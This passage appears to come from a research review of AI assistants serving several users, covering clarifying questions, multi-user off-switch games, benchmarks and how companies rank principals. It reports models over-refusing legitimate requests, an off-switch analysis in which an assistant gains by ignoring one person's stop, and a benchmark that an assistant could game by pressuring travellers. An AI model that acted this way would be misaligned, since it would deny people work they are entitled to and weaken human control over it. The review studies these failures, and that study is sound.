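In theory the value of information is never negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer. It is zero when no answer would change the decision. For example, if the assistant maximised the expected minimum instead of the sum, B would be the best choice in every row, so the same answers would have no value. The value of a question to a group therefore depends on the welfare rule.

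When to ask also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues combined two guessing games, one that awarded 1 point for identifying an animal and one that awarded 10 points for diagnosing a disease. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14. Asking until confidence passed a threshold scored 11.49, even with the best threshold for that game. Across their four tasks and a range of penalties per question, their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons.

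### How REVOIR decides

Real requests seldom come with a short list of possible objectives. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to write the list. Their method, REVOIR, builds on the assistance game. In its question-answering version, it works like this at each turn:

1. The model writes five guesses about what the user means, in ordinary language, and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation so far.
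2. It proposes five questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under every guess, revises the weights and drafts a response.
3. It scores those responses against the guesses and subtracts the cost of the messages. A message costs nothing until it exceeds the number of words the user is willing to read or write.
4. It compares the best question with acting immediately. If the user can correct a wrong response, the value of acting includes what the correction would teach.

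The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions whose right answers depend on what the user has in mind. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. These results are for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the conversation ended at the first answer.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
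| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct with 20 samples and a vote | 5.6 | 0.564 |

The differences in correctness are small, and voting over 20 samples beat REVOIR, though it used far more computation. REVOIR's clearer advantage is that it asks fewer questions when they are burdensome. When users could correct answers, it was also the only method that reduced its total number of questions and corrections. The others asked more questions, although a correction would often have sufficed.

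The second test, ADAPT, is a simulated kitchen where users have hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 per cent, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions.

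Thinking for longer didn't lead an ordinary reasoning model to ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. It asked very few questions above the "low" setting, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers suggest that the model spends the extra effort composing an answer instead of considering whether it needs more information.

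REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so when two answers are useful only in combination, it may ask for neither. All the users in these tests were simulated, although human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

### Reducing uncertainty or listing the possibilities

Many other methods choose the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way, rewarding questions whose answers raised the probability the model gave to the true goal. In simulated customer service, it raised the average success rate of five larger models from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. In another test with one of these models, success rose as the limit on questions increased, then levelled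 off or fell. Deng and colleagues attribute the levelling off or fall to distracting information.

A question can reduce uncertainty without improving the decision. Suppose Ana has just said that she feels strongly. Restaurant A's total score is now 0.9, and nothing Ben says about how strongly he feels could make another restaurant score higher. But the assistant is almost as unsure about Ben's answer as it would be about a coin toss, so a method that aims only to reduce uncertainty would still ask him.

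An assistant can also answer every reading of a request at once. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, it covered all the valid answers 61 per cent of the time. Its answers were closer to the correct ones than those of an earlier system that asked clarifying questions, although the two systems used different underlying models. The new model also tended to treat clear questions as ambiguous, and only 41 per cent of the answers it listed for them were correct.

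People may prefer a clarifying question to a full list of answers. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) reports a test in which three people compared the two approaches on each of 100 ambiguous questions. Most of the three preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33. A list showing that A suits Ana, C suits Ben and B is a compromise might help them negotiate, but the assistant can't book all three.

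### Whom to ask first

These systems all assume one user, so the person who answers the assistant's question is also the person it serves, the one who bears the burden of answering and the one who can say whether the result is right. With several users, these can be different people.

Research on choosing among several people mostly assumes that they want the same thing. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato et al., 2023) models an assistant that can act or consult one of several people, who share one reward function but differ in reliability and in the cost of consulting them. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) describes a method that selects the person whose answer is expected to bring the assistant's beliefs closest to the truth. This is sometimes a less reliable person, whose mistakes show that two options are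 close in value. If Ana and Ben want the same thing, an assistant could consult only Ana, but if their objectives differ, her answers about what she wants can't replace his.

The assistant can ask Ana and Ben one at a time, starting with Ana. If she is intense, it books A and stops. If she is moderate, it asks Ben, whose answer is worth 0.08. This achieves the full expected total of 0.88 with an average of 1.4 questions instead of two.

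But the order affects who benefits, even if everyone is honest.

| | Ana's expected value | Ben's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No questions, coin toss between A and C | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Ask Ana first | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ask a randomly chosen person first | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Ana gains from being asked first because the assistant never finds out when Ben's preference is intense too. An assistant that always started with whoever replied fastest would raise the total benefit but leave slower colleagues worse off than if it had asked nobody. Choosing the first person at random fixes this without adding any downside.

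The closest test with several users is the meeting task of Yang and colleagues, where an assistant must find a time that suits every required attendee and ask for any availability it lacks. The best of 26 models, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time. Its success rate was 85.2 per cent when attendees disclosed all their availability and 75.0 per cent when they disclosed only part. Llama 3 70B often settled on a time before asking for missing information, and once announced a consensus although a participant had said they couldn't attend. Larger groups succeeded less often and took more turns.

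Scheduling is a fairly easy kind of conflict. A time either works for someone or it doesn't, so the assistant in this test doesn't have to compare how strongly people prefer different times. The attendees also have little to gain by misleading it.

### Self-interested answers and uneven costs

Ana has a reason to mislead the assistant when it asks how strongly she feels. If she is moderate and says so, the assistant asks Ben, and she can expect only 0.17. If she claims to be intense, she gets A, which is worth 0.6 to her. She would therefore claim to be intense whether or not she was, and the question would be worth nothing. If half of moderate people answered honestly, asking only Ana would be worth half as much as if they all did.

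The assistant can recover part of the value by asking both people to choose between B and a coin toss between A and C, and booking B only if both prefer it. This still gives neither of them a reason to lie. Moderate people choose B and intense people choose the toss. The expected total is 0.81, which is 0.04 more than acting immediately and a third of the gain that honest answers to the original questions would provide. The assistant books B when both people are moderate, but it doesn't learn which of them cares more.

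Answering questions also takes time, and the person who answers may not benefit. If Cara manages the office and knows what everyone eats, an assistant that considers only the group's total benefit might send every question to her, even if she isn't coming to dinner. Asking her would look worthwhile even after subtracting her time from the group's gain, but she wouldn't be compensated for it.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address a related problem in collecting training data. An AI model predicts what many people prefer, more accurately for some than for others, and the developers can afford to check only some of the predictions with the people themselves. The method gives each possible question a priority of roughly

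expected gain in accuracy × the person's importance × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where a lower ρ favours people whom the model represents poorly. At ρ = −5, for example, a question to someone with an accuracy score of 0.6 counts about 2.7 times as much as an equally informative question to someone at 0.8. In simulations that favoured poorly represented people and a designated group, real answers to 20 per cent of the questions recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the benefit of having them all. This method shares out the assistant's attention fairly, but it doesn't limit how many questions one person has to answer. Nor does better knowledge of someone's wishes guarantee that the assistant will act on them.

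### When one person's correction undoes another's

REVOIR sometimes acts without asking because the user can easily correct it. In a group, a correction that solves the problem for one person may only create one for someone else. Suppose the assistant books A, Ben changes the booking to C, Ana changes it back, and both do the same again. If each correction subtracts 0.05 points, they have lost 0.2 points and the booking is A again.

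An assistant that treats the latest message as a correction from "the user" can't get out of this loop. The assistant should instead treat Ben's correction as evidence about Ben only. Once Ana has changed the booking back, it has good reason to think neither was correcting a mistake, so it should stop rebooking and ask them both about B. Similarly, Ana's "great, thanks" doesn't mean that Ben has agreed.

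Current models may settle such conflicts by the order of the messages. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions arrived. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first only 23 to 63 per cent of the time. The study compared sources such as the operator, the user and saved memory, but not several users. If the pattern carries over to group chats, the booking could depend on who wrote last.

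An assistant can at least check for conflict before it acts. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that takes in each user's likes, dislikes and arguments. It checks for conflicts, such as an option that one person likes and another dislikes, before selecting an option.

### Letting someone stop the assistant

An assistant can also announce its plan and let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when it has an incentive to do so. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know whether the action will help.

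Suppose the action is worth 1 point to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows the value would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. With U for the value of the action, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of

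P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

which is 0.4 here. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, because the person's decision tells the robot whether the action is good.

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. In the example, the robot should act without waiting if the person chooses wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

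They did not study the effect of adding a second person and left it to future work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation, but still gives both the same payoff.

In the example of Ana and Ben, even a perfectly rational person can stop the wrong actions. Suppose they already have a table at C, and the assistant proposes moving to B. It assigns probability 0.9 to both being moderate and 0.1 to both being intense. If they are moderate, the move gives Ana 0.4 more and Ben 0.2 less, so the total rises by 0.2. If they are intense, the total falls by 0.7.

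| What the assistant does | Both moderate | Both intense | Expected change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the booking without waiting | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.11 |
| Lets Ben stop it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets Ana stop it | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.11 |
| Lets someone who wants the highest total stop it | +0.2 | 0 | +0.18 |

Ben always stops the move because he always prefers C, and Ana never does because she always prefers B. The assistant therefore can't learn from either decision whether the move is good for the group. If the assistant maximises the total, it does better by ignoring Ben than by waiting for him, so it no longer has an incentive to leave his off switch alone.

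The incentive can return if stopping the assistant takes Ben some effort. If objecting took 0.3 points of effort, he would object only when he was intense and stood to lose 0.8. Waiting for him would then be worth 0.15 after subtracting his effort. Requiring effort to object might suit a dinner booking, but making an emergency stop hard to use would defeat its purpose.

Stopping the assistant is more informative when it leaves nobody with an advantage than when it returns the group to someone's preferred option. Ben gains by stopping the move because he keeps his favourite restaurant. If stopping left everyone without a table, he would rather let the assistant book B, which is worth 0.4 or 0.1 to him, so an objection would suggest that he knew of some other problem.

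The assistant still has reasons to defer to Ben even when his interests differ from the group's. He may know something that matters to everyone, such as that B has closed. The assistant couldn't infer this from his decision to stop the move, since he would stop it anyway, but it can ask for his reason and check it. Waiting may also do little harm if the assistant can make the booking an hour later, whereas it may be unable to get a cancelled table back.

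The assistant's estimate of the group's gain is also less reliable than it appears in the table, because it depends on the designer's choice of scale and welfare rule. If the assistant overrode Ben whenever the estimated total was high enough, Ana could get him overridden by exaggerating.

Designers can also make deference independent of these calculations. Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The assistant should neither block the stop nor trigger it, whatever it believes about the task. When several people share the assistant, someone still has to decide who may stop it and who may restart it. Designers could let anyone pause it but require both Ana and Ben to agree before it resumes. Ben could then refuse to restart it until he got C, so the group might reserve the pause for possible harm and settle disagreements about restaurants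 in another way.

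## What language-model assistants do when users conflict

The theory treats Ana's and Ben's instructions as evidence about two separate objectives, but language models usually receive both people's messages as if one user had written them. Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways to lay out a conversation.

| Format | Roles in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Single user | system, user, assistant |
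| Several users sharing a role | system, user (with names written into the text), assistant |
| A role for each user | system, Ana, Ben, assistant |

Their own tests used the shared role, so names became ordinary text. This matters because in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, every message has a role, such as developer or user, and the role determines which instruction prevails in a conflict. The message format has no field for which user wrote a message, so Ana and Ben have equal authority. If an application pastes their names into the text, Ana could add a line that looks as though Ben wrote it.

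Training rests on the same assumption. Developers first train the model on conversations that each have one good reply. They then fit a reward model, which has no variable for the person a reply affects. If an annotator reads Ana's and Ben's messages and prefers the reply that books A, that reply's reward goes up, but the data don't record that it suited Ana and disappointed Ben.

Changing the format of users' names may not help much. Yang and colleagues tried marking names with "says", a colon or XML tags, and found that the choice made little difference to how well models controlled access to confidential information. They did not test a model trained with a separate role for each user.

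### Tests with a stated rule

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark with three tasks. In each task, a rule written in advance determines the correct answer.

| Task | Rule that fixes the correct answer | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | The person with more authority prevails, and requests must fit a stated company goal | Choosing the right requests; carrying them out |
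| Confidential information | Only people on a list may see it | Keeping it from others; giving it to those on the list |
| Scheduling a meeting | The time must suit every required attendee | Share of meetings scheduled correctly |

In the first task, authority runs from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. The selection score is

2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

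as a percentage. If four requests are valid and a model accepts five, including three of the valid ones, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 67. Execution accuracy is the share of checkable requirements that the model's answer meets, such as a limit of 100 words.

Gemini-3-Pro had the best selection score, 97.3, and Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 96.9. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but its successor GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have.

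When requests conflicted, execution accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 92.4 to 82.0 for Qwen3.5-397B and from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3. The conflicting requests may also have been harder to carry out, so the researchers tested four other models with one user's request alone. The table shows how much lower accuracy was on requests from the conflicting set than on requests from the compatible set.

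| Model | Gap with all users present, in points | Gap with one user alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 17.3 | 20.8 |

Removing the other users eliminated most or all of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, so conflict probably caused it. For GPT-5.2 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5, most or all of the gap remained, which suggests that the requests themselves were harder. GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.5-397B were not tested this way, so it isn't clear how much of their drop came from conflict.

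Job titles can also influence a model that has been told to ignore them. In one variant, the researchers usually gave the highest authority to someone with a junior job title and told the model to disregard titles. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the accuracy of the other three models tested barely changed.

Some models protected confidential information largely by refusing too many requests. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but gave authorised people what they asked for only 60.4 per cent of the time. Claude-Sonnet-5 did so 84.1 per cent of the time, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for serving authorised people.

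Scheduling was the hardest task, with a best success rate of 80.1 per cent. Much of the difficulty came from dealing with several people. When a single organiser answered for everyone using the same calendars, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0 to 94.4 per cent when all availability was known from the start.

Yang and colleagues warn that their scenarios and users are artificial. Human judges checked only 60 cases. The scheduling scores also depend on which model plays the users, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when that model was weaker. Yang and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested, reached ChatGPT in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

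### Following a ranking is not inferring goals

Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's general task as maximising a weighted sum of users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and access. But in each test they set the weights, utilities and rules themselves. They say this tests whether models comply with explicit policies, and they leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

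Suppose Ana has authority 8 and Ben has authority 4. Under the benchmark's rule, the instruction "do A" takes priority whether B is worth 0.4 or nothing to each of them. An assistant that inferred B was the best compromise and booked it would fail, because nobody asked for B.

An experiment on inference would need users whose instructions don't reveal their goals. Researchers could write two versions of Ana and Ben, one in which both value B at 0.4 and one in which each cares only about their favourite. Both pairs would open with "do A" and "do C". A good assistant would ask about B, and then book it only for the pair that values it. The researchers could measure how much value each choice loses compared with the best option, and add three variations:

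- Show the assistant everyone's values. If it still chooses badly, the problem is how it weighs people's interests, not how it infers them.
- Tell it to maximise either the sum or the minimum, in cases where the two rules lead to different restaurants.
- Let the users exaggerate.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. It has 650 group trips, with an average of 4.2 simulated travellers with preferences. Each traveller has a hidden table of what they require, prefer, avoid and reject. A traveller's opening message reveals one to three of these, and they say more only if the assistant addresses them or a strong preference is at risk. The assistant records what it thinks each person wants and produces one plan.

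A plan gains 2 points for satisfying a strong preference and 1 for a weak one, and loses the same amounts for violating them. The fairness score is the least satisfied traveller's points as a percentage of the most satisfied traveller's.

| Model | Preferences found | Average utility | Fairness | Feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 10.47 | 54.2 | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.66 | 52.1 | 7% |
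| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.63 | 44.9 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 7.21 | 48.1 | 1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro found twice as many preferences as Qwen3.6-Max, but its plans scored only 8 per cent higher on utility. GPT-5.1 found as many as Qwen3.6-Max but made much less use of them. So learning what people want and planning around it seem to be partly separate skills. Most of the plans scored for utility also couldn't be carried out as written, since at least 88 per cent of each model's plans failed a basic check on matters such as transport or lodging.

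The benchmark avoids some of the hardest parts of the theory. A "must" is worth 2 points for every traveller, so the assistant doesn't have to put people's preferences on a common scale. The travellers answer according to their tables and don't exaggerate. If a traveller agrees to compromise, the researchers score the plan against that person's revised preferences, so an assistant could raise its score by pressuring whoever compromises most easily.

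Other tests cover parts of the problem. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) examines whether models can extract each person's implicit preferences from a group chat about where to eat, but the models don't choose a restaurant. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that models can generally uncover a single user's unstated preferences through conversation, though success varies considerably between tasks. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) also involves only one person, and models had mixed success identifying that person's hidden goals in planning puzzles.

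*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) studies how models weigh people's interests when distributing benefits. Promising the model a reward for equal distributions, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised its fairness score by 0.08 on average. How a model balances fairness and efficiency therefore depends partly on its prompt, so a developer who doesn't choose a welfare rule can't assume the model will apply a stable one.

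### Loyalty to one side

Sometimes only one person in a conversation is the assistant's principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies assistants that talk to another party on someone's behalf. In one example, an assistant is selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would privately accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price and then threatens to leave. The assistant fails if it reveals the $12,000 figure, gives in to pressure or hints that the owner is desperate. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from the owner, such as summarising her own notes.

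Their benchmark has 75 items, and they compared 13 models on a core set of 36. They tested each model on every item with three prompts, two of which included rules about loyalty. Nine models failed in fewer than 20 per cent of cases, three failed in 54 to 75 per cent, and one fell in between. The three worst models failed to do something they should have done in 67 per cent of cases and leaked information in 3 per cent. For the nine best, these figures were 14 and 12 per cent, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked the worst models as the most loyal.

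Li and Shi also tried to improve loyalty by giving models a prompt with seven ranked rules and by training smaller models to imitate a larger model that had the prompt. Across models, they observed that fewer leaks came with more unnecessary refusals, and neither method improved on that trade-off.

This kind of loyalty is the wrong goal for an assistant that Ana and Ben share. If Ana privately admits that B is nearly as good as A, an assistant negotiating for her should keep that from Ben, but one serving both of them needs to use it, because it is the reason to book B. The assistant could book B without repeating what she said, though Ben may still guess that she was willing to compromise.

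### Software that keeps track of users

Developers can also enforce authority outside the model. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built software with four parts:

1. A gatekeeper looks up each user's authority and permissions before the model sees anything.
2. A mediator decides which requests take priority and writes a plan for each user.
3. A separate copy of the model answers each user, without access to the others' conversation histories.
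4. A checker blocks answers that contain forbidden information, and sends back answers that break a checkable requirement.

They tested it with four models on the instruction and confidentiality tasks from Muses-Bench. No forbidden information reached an unauthorised user. With a DeepSeek model, the share of authorised people who got what they needed rose from 60 to 99 per cent. With a GPT model, the weakest of the four at following instructions, accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 31 to 78 per cent.

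The perfect privacy result needs some caution because the checker and the scoring both look for listed secrets in the answers, and could miss a secret that the model had reworded. The instruction test also uses the same checks to request revisions and to mark the final answers. This doesn't explain most of the improvement, though, because the GPT model's accuracy on compatible requests rose from 42 to 83 per cent before any revision, and the revisions brought it to 91.

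The software can't settle a tie, though. Fan and colleagues define an acceptable action as one that meets all the core goals of whoever has the most authority. If Ana and Ben share the top rank and their core goals are A and C, a single dinner can't satisfy both, so no action is acceptable. If the software treated the two requests as optional, it would give them equal weight, but B would still score zero because neither person asked for it.

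### How companies rank the people a model serves

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rankings of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build on Claude, and then to users. The order isn't strict. For example, a business can restrict what Claude does for users, but it can't direct Claude to work against their basic interests. A business can also tell Claude how much authority each user has and over which matters.

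OpenAI's order has five levels:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which come from OpenAI.
3. Instructions from developers.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override.

For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if a user asks for a humorous insult, the model should generally provide one despite a lower-ranked default against abuse. These levels come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. The changes OpenAI lists for its December 2025 and August 2026 updates concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

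Either ranking settles most ordinary conflicts between a developer and a user. If a company's booking tool permits only restaurant A, Ben's request for C fails, and the assistant doesn't need to know how much he wanted C.

Conflicts between two users of equal rank are harder to resolve. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level. That makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if Ana says "do A" and Ben then says "do C" in the same user role, on a literal reading the assistant should plan the dinner Ben's way because he wrote last. Ana could reverse the result by repeating her instruction. Under Anthropic's approach, a business could avoid this by putting Ana in charge of restaurants and Ben in charge of the budget. If it doesn't, they have equal standing and the assistant needs another way to choose.

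The assistant also can't tell from a ranking what an order means. Suppose their manager outranks them both and says "keep it cheap". The assistant has to work out whether she would accept B, which requires inference about only one person. OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about a user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. If the manager says "book somewhere they'll both enjoy", the assistant must infer Ana's and Ben's values and decide how to balance them, even though the manager's authority is clear.

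When a ranking does apply, a developer can do without some of the theory's assumptions.

| Assumption | With a strict ranking |
|---|---|
| Everyone's values are on a common scale | Unnecessary, because the assistant doesn't compare them |
| People report honestly how strongly they feel | Unnecessary, because strength doesn't affect who prevails |
| The assistant has a model of how people choose their words | Still necessary when the highest-ranked person's order is ambiguous |
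| People and the assistant share beliefs about the facts | Still necessary, because the highest-ranked person may be wrong about the traffic |

People may still lie, but about their rank instead of their preferences. Muses-Bench includes users who falsely claim to have permission. A gatekeeper that checks identities outside the conversation defends against them better than a model's judgement does.

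The benchmark scores don't measure the harm a ranking does to the people at the bottom of it. Yang and colleagues say that the hierarchy in their tests is not a recommendation. They want authority to come from explicit policies that people can inspect, such as rules based on who owns a task, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decision.
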